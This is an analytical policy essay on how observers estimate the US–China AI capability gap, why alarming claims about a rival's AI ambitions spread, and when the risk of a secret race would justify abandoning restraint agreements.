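The cybersecurity results matter most to a bank worried about hackers. For an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, how far behind a rival is at building its next model matters more, and none of these tests measures that directly.

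### The 2026 estimates side by side

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure appeared in the Chinese state press but came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American financial company.

A percentage gap in scores does not convert to a fixed number of months. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leading model and 93 days behind. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index, 5 percent below the leader's 58. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics benchmark and 55 percent behind on its cybersecurity challenges. The 3 percent figure and an estimate of several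 months can therefore both be correct.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its latest broad evaluation of a Chinese model, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to one four months older. Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did not estimate the gap in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cybersecurity estimate, from October.

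| Date (2026) | Source | Model tested | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | about 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January | general ability | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
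| July, updated August | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | cybersecurity | "significantly below" the leaders |
| October | China Daily, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | best Chinese models | performance scores | about 3 percent |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | 93 days |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of two, but they concern different models and different skills. American models also improved unusually fast in cybersecurity in April 2026, when UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing. Chinese developers may have needed longer to match those jumps than to keep up in other skills.

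Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use but not download. This is only a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as the leading Chinese model. Some Chinese models are closed, so a comparison limited to open weights could miss the best Chinese one.

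Even whether the gap is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. Epoch's estimate of the average gap in general ability grew from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

Kimi K3 produced the sharpest disagreement. On 22 July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead appeared to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the rivalry at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 wrote that the benchmark results, taken at face value, put Kimi K3 level with American models launched 7 to 49 days earlier, but doubted that these results settled the matter.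 The day after Chow's article, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 tests, while the strongest models had succeeded in 20 on average.

### Training for the test and copying a rival

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks like those in a public benchmark, or on the benchmark's own questions, sometimes by accident. The model then looks more capable than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Similarly, CAISI's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on a public software benchmark and 16 points below on a private one.

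This is suggestive, but private benchmarks may also be harder or test different skills. Their owners decide what goes into them, and CAISI's mandate includes helping to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI did commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them afterward to get a flattering answer.

Testers can also underestimate a rival if they don't set up its model to perform at its best. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without instructions that Z.ai recommended. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to each one.

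Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of a rival's model, further complicates the comparison. ABC News reported that the US government has accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. A company that copies can score well without being able to make the next advance itself, so a small gap in scores may hide a larger gap in research ability. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, a pause by American companies would slow them too.

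Graylin objects in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that most laboratories worldwide distil each other's models. For instance, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5. These facts make it unlikely that copying explains most Chinese progress, but they don't show how much it contributed to any particular model. The best evidence on that is in American companies' private records of who used their models.

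Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may leave recognisable gaps in the new model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at attacking software. American companies block many requests for help with such attacks, so a developer copying their models would have few answers to learn from. That is plausible, but a developer that had put less effort into cybersecurity would get similar results.

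### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these comparisons count from a model's release date, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This private progress is the largest omission from the public evidence, and leaving it out can make the gap look too small or too large.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model *G* days after an American company released an equally good one. If the American company had its model for *a* days before release and the Chinese company had its own for *b* days, the gap between the two companies in development is *G* + *a* − *b* days.

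The estimated gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends heavily on which dates are compared. Raschka counted 64 days from the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to the publication of Kimi's weights, but Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, which cuts the gap to 52 days. If Anthropic had finished its model three months before releasing it, and Moonshot one month before, Moonshot would have finished 112 days after Anthropic. If the delays were swapped, Moonshot would have finished 8 days before Anthropic. These delays are hypothetical because neither company publishes its own, but delays of this size do occur. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later.

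Limited releases cause a similar problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On one benchmark of that skill, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, the best generally available model at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57. Including Mythos nearly doubles the American lead, from 19 points to 36.

American companies probably hold their strongest models back for longer than Chinese companies do, since they have more reason to worry about misuse and less need to win attention. If so, public benchmark figures understate the American lead. A secret Chinese programme would have the opposite effect, and public benchmarks could not detect it. If a restraint agreement limited the models that companies release but not the ones they train, each side would lose its best evidence about the other's progress.

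### Chips, buildings, papers, people and spies

Analysts estimate what AI work a rival might be doing in private by looking at what the work requires, usually starting with chips. A country's stock is roughly the chips it has imported, made and smuggled in, minus those that have worn out. Its companies can also rent chips abroad.

Each part is hard to count. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The uncertainty about smuggling was as large as the official estimate of Huawei's output. Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Huawei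 had used intermediaries to get more than two million chip components from Taiwan's main manufacturer, enough for about a million of its best AI chips.

Even when the trade is legal, analysts can overestimate China's stock of chips by counting permitted sales as deliveries. The US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold by the spring of 2026, partly because the Chinese government required its companies to get approval.

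Even with an exact count of a rival's chips, an observer would not know what the chips were used for or how well they were used. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. Yet the two models score less than two points apart on Epoch's index.

Satellite images show new data centres, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can use the power supply to estimate how many chips a site could hold. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs one to two kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site could run 50,000 to 100,000 chips. The building may be half empty, though, or its chips may be serving customers, and a company can spread one training run over several sites. Images are most useful for setting an upper limit on what a known site could do.

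Technical papers describe methods that satellite images cannot show. Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers with their major models, according to Graylin, while the leading American companies now disclose much less. But companies choose what to publish and can stop publishing. The number of papers a country publishes measures how much research it does, but is a poor guide to how good its best model is.

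Job advertisements and researchers' careers can reveal a new project early, if analysts look at the right people. A 2025 study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Analysts watching mainly for Chinese scientists returning from American laboratories would have missed them.

Spies and intercepted messages could reveal an unreleased model, its test results and its developers' plans. Outsiders cannot check intelligence reports, however, and a source inside one company may know nothing about its competitors. Graylin claims that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. This is hard to confirm because governments rarely admit what they knew, but neither government acted as though it had expected the release.

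### DeepSeek R1

When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts thought it led China in AI by at least three years, Chow reports. Some American policymakers and companies also assumed that China could imitate but not innovate, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

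Stock markets fell sharply a week later, and much of the alarm concerned a training cost of about $5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which the company had built R1. It covered only V3's final training, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

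Outsiders could check the claim. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (learned numbers) the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To complete them in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have run at about a third of its rated speed for standard arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run. DeepSeek could have lied about the amount of text, but its figures were consistent with one another.

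Estimates of DeepSeek's total compute varied far more. The company reported using 2,048 chips for V3. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American rules barred from China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types, including weaker ones that Nvidia had designed for legal sale there. It put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. That estimate and the $5.6 million figure can both be right, because the $5.6 million covers only the rental value of a single training run.

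People also confused the cost of training with the price of using the model. Epoch wrote that month that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, but this figure mainly compared what customers paid. A company can charge less because it is more efficient or because it accepts a smaller profit.

Later evidence suggested that R1 was not a fraud and had not ended the American lead. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the extra training for R1 had cost only $294,000. This fits Amodei's argument, made when R1 came out, that the new kind of training was still so cheap that several companies could reach the front for a while, but that the leaders would pull away as they spent more on it. *How far behind are open models?* does find that the gap was smallest around R1's release. On Raschka's measure, however, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro later came closer than R1 had. The advantage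 Amodei expected from greater spending has shown up on some tests but not on others.

Much of the competition that JPMorganChase concludes R1 revealed was already public. DeepSeek had published the V3 report, including the cost and its limits, about a month before the markets reacted. Collecting more intelligence would not have helped people who were not reading what DeepSeek had already published.

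### How the gap looks from China

Chinese analysts work from different evidence. They cannot download the leading American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. Outsiders also know less about how American companies train their models than about how Chinese companies do. Epoch labels its compute estimate for a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 "Confident" and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 "Speculative". But American companies disclose a lot about their spending and data centres, partly because investors demand it.

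Chinese experts' estimates of the gap are close to the smaller Western ones. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. The earlier figure looks too high for late 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was just under ten months behind on yaroslavvb's index. Zhang may, however, have meant an earlier period or something broader than test scores. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities.

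Some Chinese observers described Mythos as a "reverse DeepSeek", JPMorganChase reports, because this time an American model was unexpectedly strong. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News. He gave no public estimate of the American lead. To estimate it, his analysts would have to add time for the models that American companies have not released, and they could not tell from public evidence whether to add two months or ten.

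## Why alarming claims about a rival prevail

A government cannot easily act on an estimate that ranges from a few weeks to ten months. By the time it decides, somebody has usually picked one figure, which tends to come from the alarming end of the range. Organisations that gain from alarm promote the high figure. Politicians and companies repeat it because it supports something they already want, and words like "could" are lost between the analyst's report and the speech.

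These pressures are stronger when the claim is about a rival's aims, which nobody can test the way they can test a model. One example is the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task.

### The call for an AI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission called for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a defence rating that would give the project national priority. It defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest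 human minds at every task.

The evidence in the same chapter was less alarming. The commission found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total compute. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and it thought China was unlikely to catch up by itself in making high-end AI chips at scale with current technology. It warned that Chinese progress would threaten American leadership if China overcame its weak economy, US restrictions and the waste in its state-directed system. These findings describe a serious competitor, but they don't show that China was trying to build AGI.

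One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence and published his findings in Obsolete as *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when urging the United States to build it. Lovely concluded that the report didn't support Helberg's claim, though he didn't say that the claim was false. He also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The errors don't make the commission's recommendation wrong, but they suggest that it had little technical help with it.

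Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, gave a different reason for it. He told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument can be made without evidence that China is racing, and no evidence could count against it.

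### Organisations that gain from alarm

Some AI companies now stand to gain from alarm about a rival's progress, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their lobbying to 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

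Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Helberg was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The timing doesn't prove that their warnings caused the increase, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

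Not every company gains from alarm about China. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips there, called export controls "misguided". The critics have a stake too, because the Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper in which the article's author and editor argue that the race is largely a misconception.

### Politicians and firms that repeat the claim

Once a claim about a rival is circulating, people who did not make it use it for their own purposes. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. Anthropic's chief executive has cited the rivalry as a reason to restrict chip sales, but David Sacks, when he was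 the White House's AI adviser, cited it as a reason to spread American technology as widely as possible. Because each of them had a separate use for the threat, their agreement about it is weak evidence that the threat is real.

Figures can lose their context as people repeat them. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. *Two Loops*, a paper by the commission's staff, gives Luong's (2026) estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Even if the Chinese figure were $98 billion, a higher estimate, the four American companies would have spent more than three times as much. Wang spoke earlier and may have meant only military or government spending, so these figures don't refute his claim.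 But anyone who remembered only "three times more" would have badly misjudged the overall balance of spending.

Politicians also have less to fear from a false alarm than from missing a real threat. Few voters would punish them for worrying too much, and if the threat never appears, they can credit their own warning. Randall Schriver, another commissioner, told Axios that he worried less about light regulation than about Americans being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

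### How "could" disappears

Near the start of its chapter, the commission says that new technologies "could transform society". In the next sentence, it says that whichever country leads in the key ones "will tip the balance of power". Anyone who quotes only the second sentence turns a possibility into a forecast, even if they quote it accurately.

Journalists can do the same when they summarise. In May 2025 Kuiken said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and added that Americans should always assume this. He also said he thought China was performing better than many Americans understood. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with that view and attributed it to him, but the wording made his opinion and assumption sound like a finding. Reuters reported Helberg's claim about AGI without challenging it, in a story of about 300 words that far more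 people would read than the report itself.

Translation can have a similar effect, even when translators don't exaggerate. They often render the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "artificial general intelligence", but its word order is closer to "general artificial intelligence". Luong explains that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI, without equating such AI to human intelligence. An American reader could therefore mistake a plan for widely useful AI for a plan to build a superhuman one.

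The word "gap" can also mislead. In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), the engineer Christopher Mouton listed the gaps that then worried Americans, including one in AI and one in cobalt, and argued that talking about gaps makes any shortfall look like a threat to national survival. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned that the United States faced a "compute gap", but the commission reported the same month that the United States led in compute.

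### What Beijing has said and spent

China's main AI plan, the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, sets targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but doesn't commit to a particular approach. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Luong concludes that China is betting on widespread adoption and steady improvement rather than on a single breakthrough model, which is very different from what Helberg claimed.

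China's use of compute fits this reading. In Luong's comparison for 2025, the Chinese model with the most training compute was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. xAI's Grok 4, an American model, used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 33 times as many. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI by Silicon Valley's favoured methods would require.

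Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who replied to Lovely's article, passed on an account from Steve Hsu, who met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an AI arms race, partly because people expected to copy whatever the Americans achieved within a few years. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions. But the account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's R1, which changed how both countries saw Chinese AI.

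### The case that Beijing wants more

China's low spending may reflect limited access to chips more than limited ambition. If American export controls keep the best chips out of reach, Chinese companies will train smaller models whatever Beijing wants. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose its strategy or adopted it out of necessity. The state has tried to remove this obstacle by investing in the chip industry. USCC cites an estimate that state-led investment exceeded $150 billion between 2014 and early 2024, and a new $47.5 billion fund followed.

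The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Beijing also has a research institute devoted to general AI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI and thinks AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. An observer who counted only giant training runs could miss a serious programme that took this approach.

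Beijing could also change its mind quickly. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go, and two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A convincing American advance towards AGI might have a similar effect. A government running a secret project would also have no reason to announce it in a Five-Year Plan.

The public evidence supports a narrower claim than Helberg's, that China wants to lead in AI and some of its companies want to build AGI. Even hawkish arguments sometimes claim no more than this. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) gives the lessons as talent and steady research funding, which a country can pursue without a crash programme.

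### How Chinese writers describe American aims

Chinese strategists have made similar claims about the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. The writers generally saw China as behind. Many paid close attention to the "Third Offset", a strategy the Pentagon announced in 2014 to preserve America's military edge through new technology, and some saw it as an attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that falls behind in military AI may never catch up, because it may not have time during a war.

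Many of the Chinese writers in the study were military officers or defence engineers, and their institutions stood to gain from an urgent effort to catch up. One who called for such an effort worked for a state-owned defence electronics company. Li Hao and Du Yanbo cautioned against reforms based on inflated hopes for AI, but few others did. The study covers only articles with certain words in their titles, which favoured enthusiasts, and it stops in 2022. It is better evidence of what Chinese strategists fear than of what the leadership believes.

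American statements can strengthen those fears. The Trump administration opened its AI plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, according to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Companies can misjudge one another in the same way, and some have safety policies that depend on what their competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI attached conditions, including a rigorous check before any adjustment, according to AiNews. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of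 its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

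- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. This lasts until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards.

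Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies.

Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and is delaying a model under the first promise. A Chinese company then releases a model that scores nearly as well on public benchmarks, mainly because its developers trained it on similar tasks. Anthropic's staff may now doubt their lead, and that doubt is enough for the promise to lapse, even if they don't believe the rival has caught up. An alarming rumour can therefore release Anthropic from its promise, while a reassuring rumour of the same quality would not be enough to hold it to that promise.

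OpenAI's clause requires a more definite mistake. OpenAI would have to wrongly conclude, perhaps from an inflated test score, that a third company's system was high-risk, or that it lacked safeguards that its developer had just not described publicly. If OpenAI then weakened its own protections, Anthropic would see a real change. If OpenAI was also close to a highly capable model at that point, Anthropic might no longer be able to count on every competitor's safety case, and its second promise could lapse too.

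Anthropic's worry about losing ground to less careful developers is reasonable. But when a company's restraint depends on what its rivals do, that restraint is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of them.

### When interested parties are right

A company that profits from a warning can still be right. In the 1960s, even the Air Force expected fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. Kuiken's prediction of surprises also held up well, since DeepSeek released R1 two months after the commission published its report. But R1 was evidence of China's capabilities, not that Beijing was trying to build superintelligence.

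Some evidence would bear more directly on the claim of a state-run race. If the Chinese government took chips from competing companies and concentrated them at a few sites, wider adoption of AI would not easily explain it. A training run many times larger than any before it would also support the claim, especially if its developers did not plan to sell the result. If companies suddenly stopped publishing model weights and papers, that would be weaker evidence, because they also do this for commercial reasons. If Chinese companies kept publishing their best models and competing with one another for chips, that would weaken the claim.

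Schriver and Kuiken led a commission delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026, its first official visit to China since 2019. They discussed AI with Chinese officials, think tanks and companies, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). Their hosts could choose what to show them, but the commissioners could at least ask people who might know whether the claim was true.

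## When planning for the worst is rational

An official who thinks an alarming claim about a rival is probably false may still have good reason to act on it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, even a small chance that a rival is secretly racing to build it might outweigh all the benefits of a restraint agreement.

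### The case for racing on a small chance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in the section "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones because its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a comparable lead within a few years, because billions of automated scientists could work on weapons. He thinks the owner could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear forces. If AI improved itself fast enough, a head start of a few months might be decisive.

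An arms control agreement would then be very unstable. Aschenbrenner writes that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", so each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was about to. He admits that he doesn't know what Chinese leaders intend and that they might stifle AI at home, but he still wants Americans to "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

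*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is less careful. It first suggests that China's announced infrastructure spending "could be viewed as" an opening move towards a national superintelligence strategy, but two sentences later it says the race is already on. The argument from decisive advantage requires only that China might be racing.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer, a leading offensive realist, reaches a similar conclusion without discussing AI. In a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, he argued that leaders cannot know what other states will intend in the future, and that no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong. He concluded that states "have no choice but to fear each other" and compete for power, even though this sometimes means missing opportunities for peace.

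### A threshold for racing

How likely secret racing must be to justify ending restraint depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is secretly racing. If the rival is racing, a side that holds back loses *L* more than it would have by racing too. If the rival is complying, a side that ends restraint loses *C* compared with keeping the agreement.

The expected loss from holding back is *pL*, and the expected loss from racing is (1 − *p*)*C*. Racing is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

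*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the units are arbitrary. In the assurance game that Yoder and Haynes tested, *C* and *L* are both 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. If *C* is 10 and *L* is 90, the threshold is 10 percent. Aschenbrenner's argument implies a very large *L*, which lowers the threshold.

But a rival that sprints in secret may not succeed. If it has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding before anyone detects it, and a failed sprint would do no harm, *L* falls from 90 to 18 and the threshold rises to 36 percent. If the side that held back would still lose 10 from a failed sprint, *L* would be 26 and the threshold 28 percent. Two officials who agree that *p* is 20 percent can disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how likely a sprint is to succeed or how much harm a failed one would do, and more intelligence about the rival's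 intentions would not settle their argument.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, complains that advocates of racing conflate the claims that some future AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that somebody can build it soon, and that trying to build it is a country's best option once its rivals react. One can accept each claim and still doubt the next.

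Mateusz doubts that the United States could gain such an advantage soon. It failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. But Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values on others in a morally acceptable way. A rival that could only destroy another country's nuclear forces would not meet that standard, but it would still make *L* enormous.

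In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They don't claim that he is right, and they suggest that people guessing at what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

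Graylin thinks any lead would be short. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and software is easier to steal than nuclear material. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. US military certification can take more than a year, and Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model for operations against Iran. These points are strongest if the leading country waits to use its system. Graylin accepts that a country might instead launch an all-out attack with an untested system, but expects devastating retaliation.

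Theft is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He warns that American laboratories are so insecure that China could steal their best models. If he is right, an American lead would not last long enough to be decisive unless the laboratories improved their security greatly, as he urges. A secret Chinese programme might be better guarded from the start.

A writer on Chinese technology for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is sceptical of decisive advantage because China is behind in AI, but not by years. The small gap is a good reason to doubt that an American lead would be decisive, but it shouldn't reassure Americans, because a rival slightly behind would need only a short sprint to get ahead.

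The evidence on the speed of AI progress has moved in Aschenbrenner's favour. When Mateusz wrote, it was unclear whether AI could soon take over much of the work of improving AI, but by September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. Faster progress makes a large technical lead more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a lead would let a country defeat a nuclear-armed opponent.

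### How quickly the other side could respond

A secret sprint is most dangerous when it stays hidden for a long time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (the maximum). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

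Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see the other's progress as it happens. When they instead assume that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Suppose both firms are advancing at a fraction *g* of full speed and one secretly switches to full speed. After *m* months it is ahead by (1 − *g*) × *m* months of full-speed work. If *g* is 0.5, the rival is one month behind if it finds out after two months, and six months behind if it finds out after a year.

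Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But in their model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until a firm deploys it. A government might use a secret system to attack, and its rival might discover the sprint too late to respond.

### A danger both sides share

The threshold changes again if people might lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Rendall and colleagues consider this the new danger in an AI race, since earlier arms races already carried the risks of losing the race and of war.

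Suppose that racing adds 15 to a side's expected losses from this danger, whatever the rival does. Ending restraint against a complying rival then leaves that side 25 worse off instead of 10. Holding back against a racing rival is only 75 worse than joining in, because joining in brings the extra danger. The threshold therefore rises from 10 to 25 percent. If the rival's sprint also has only a one-in-five chance of success, *C* is 25, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 89 percent.

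A second racer may add less danger than the first, because the rival's own programme could already end in disaster. If joining the race added only 5, the last threshold would be 66 percent instead of 89.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when two states would race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Both states race when they value winning highly enough compared with how bad they think losing control would be, and they are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Both pause when they think losing control would be bad enough. In between, they may both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop.

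The model also has a region where the leading state pauses even though its rival is racing, because the leader is already likely to win and speeding up would mainly add danger. In this region, *L* in the threshold formula is negative, so even certainty that the rival was cheating would not justify racing.

Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control, but he thinks racing can reduce the danger. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but one with a two-month lead would not have time. If he is right, the shared danger makes *L* larger, because a side that holds back gives up its chance to proceed carefully later.

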